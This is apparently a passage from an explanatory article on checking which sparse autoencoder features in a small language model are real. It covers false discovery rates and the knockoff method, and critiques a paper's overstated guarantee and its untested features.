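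Re-testing the hits on new reviews removes most of the false ones, because a feature that passed by chance is unlikely to pass again. About 82 of the false hits would pass a second test at the 5% level, and about four would pass a third. Researchers could instead require much stronger evidence in the first test, but that would miss features with weak links, much as Ambry's strict threshold missed real variants. A compromise is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. A rate of 10% corresponds to an average PPV of 90%.

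*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, November 2025) does this with knockoffs, a method that Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015. The paper used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 film reviews. Software made a fake partner, or knockoff, for each feature tested. The knockoffs are random numbers that imitate how the features vary together, but the software generates them without using the reviews' positive or negative labels.

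Enkhbayar then trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of each review from the real features and the knockoffs together. Each feature's score, W, is the size of the weight that the classifier gives it minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A feature with no link to sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features scoring below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features score above t by luck. The method picks the smallest t for which

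(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 tested features passed. The ratio stays within 0.1 only if at most 11 features scored below −0.158.

The paper sometimes overstates its guarantee. It says researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the method limits only the average proportion of false positives over many repetitions, so any one list may contain more than 10%. The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to imitate the features accurately. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas sparse-autoencoder features are zero most of the time and usually cannot be negative. It is unclear how much this mismatch affects the error rate, but a test with planted features, some linked to the labels and some not, could measure it.

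Even a perfect set of knockoffs would protect only against chance associations. If the negative reviews were longer, a feature that responds to length would have a real statistical link with sentiment and could pass. Cancer researchers made a similar mistake with the gene *TTN*, whose mutations were real but misinterpreted. Knockoffs also cannot show whether the model uses a feature, which requires an intervention, or whether the feature's label is right.

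They also don't count misses. A feature can fail because its link is weak or because another feature carries the same information, though Enkhbayar concludes that the 75% of features that failed "represent noise or spurious correlations". The method tested only the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, leaving out the other 98%. One of the three highest scores went to a feature active on only 5% of the reviews. A feature for something as uncommon as deception would probably be active even less often, and might not have been among the 512.
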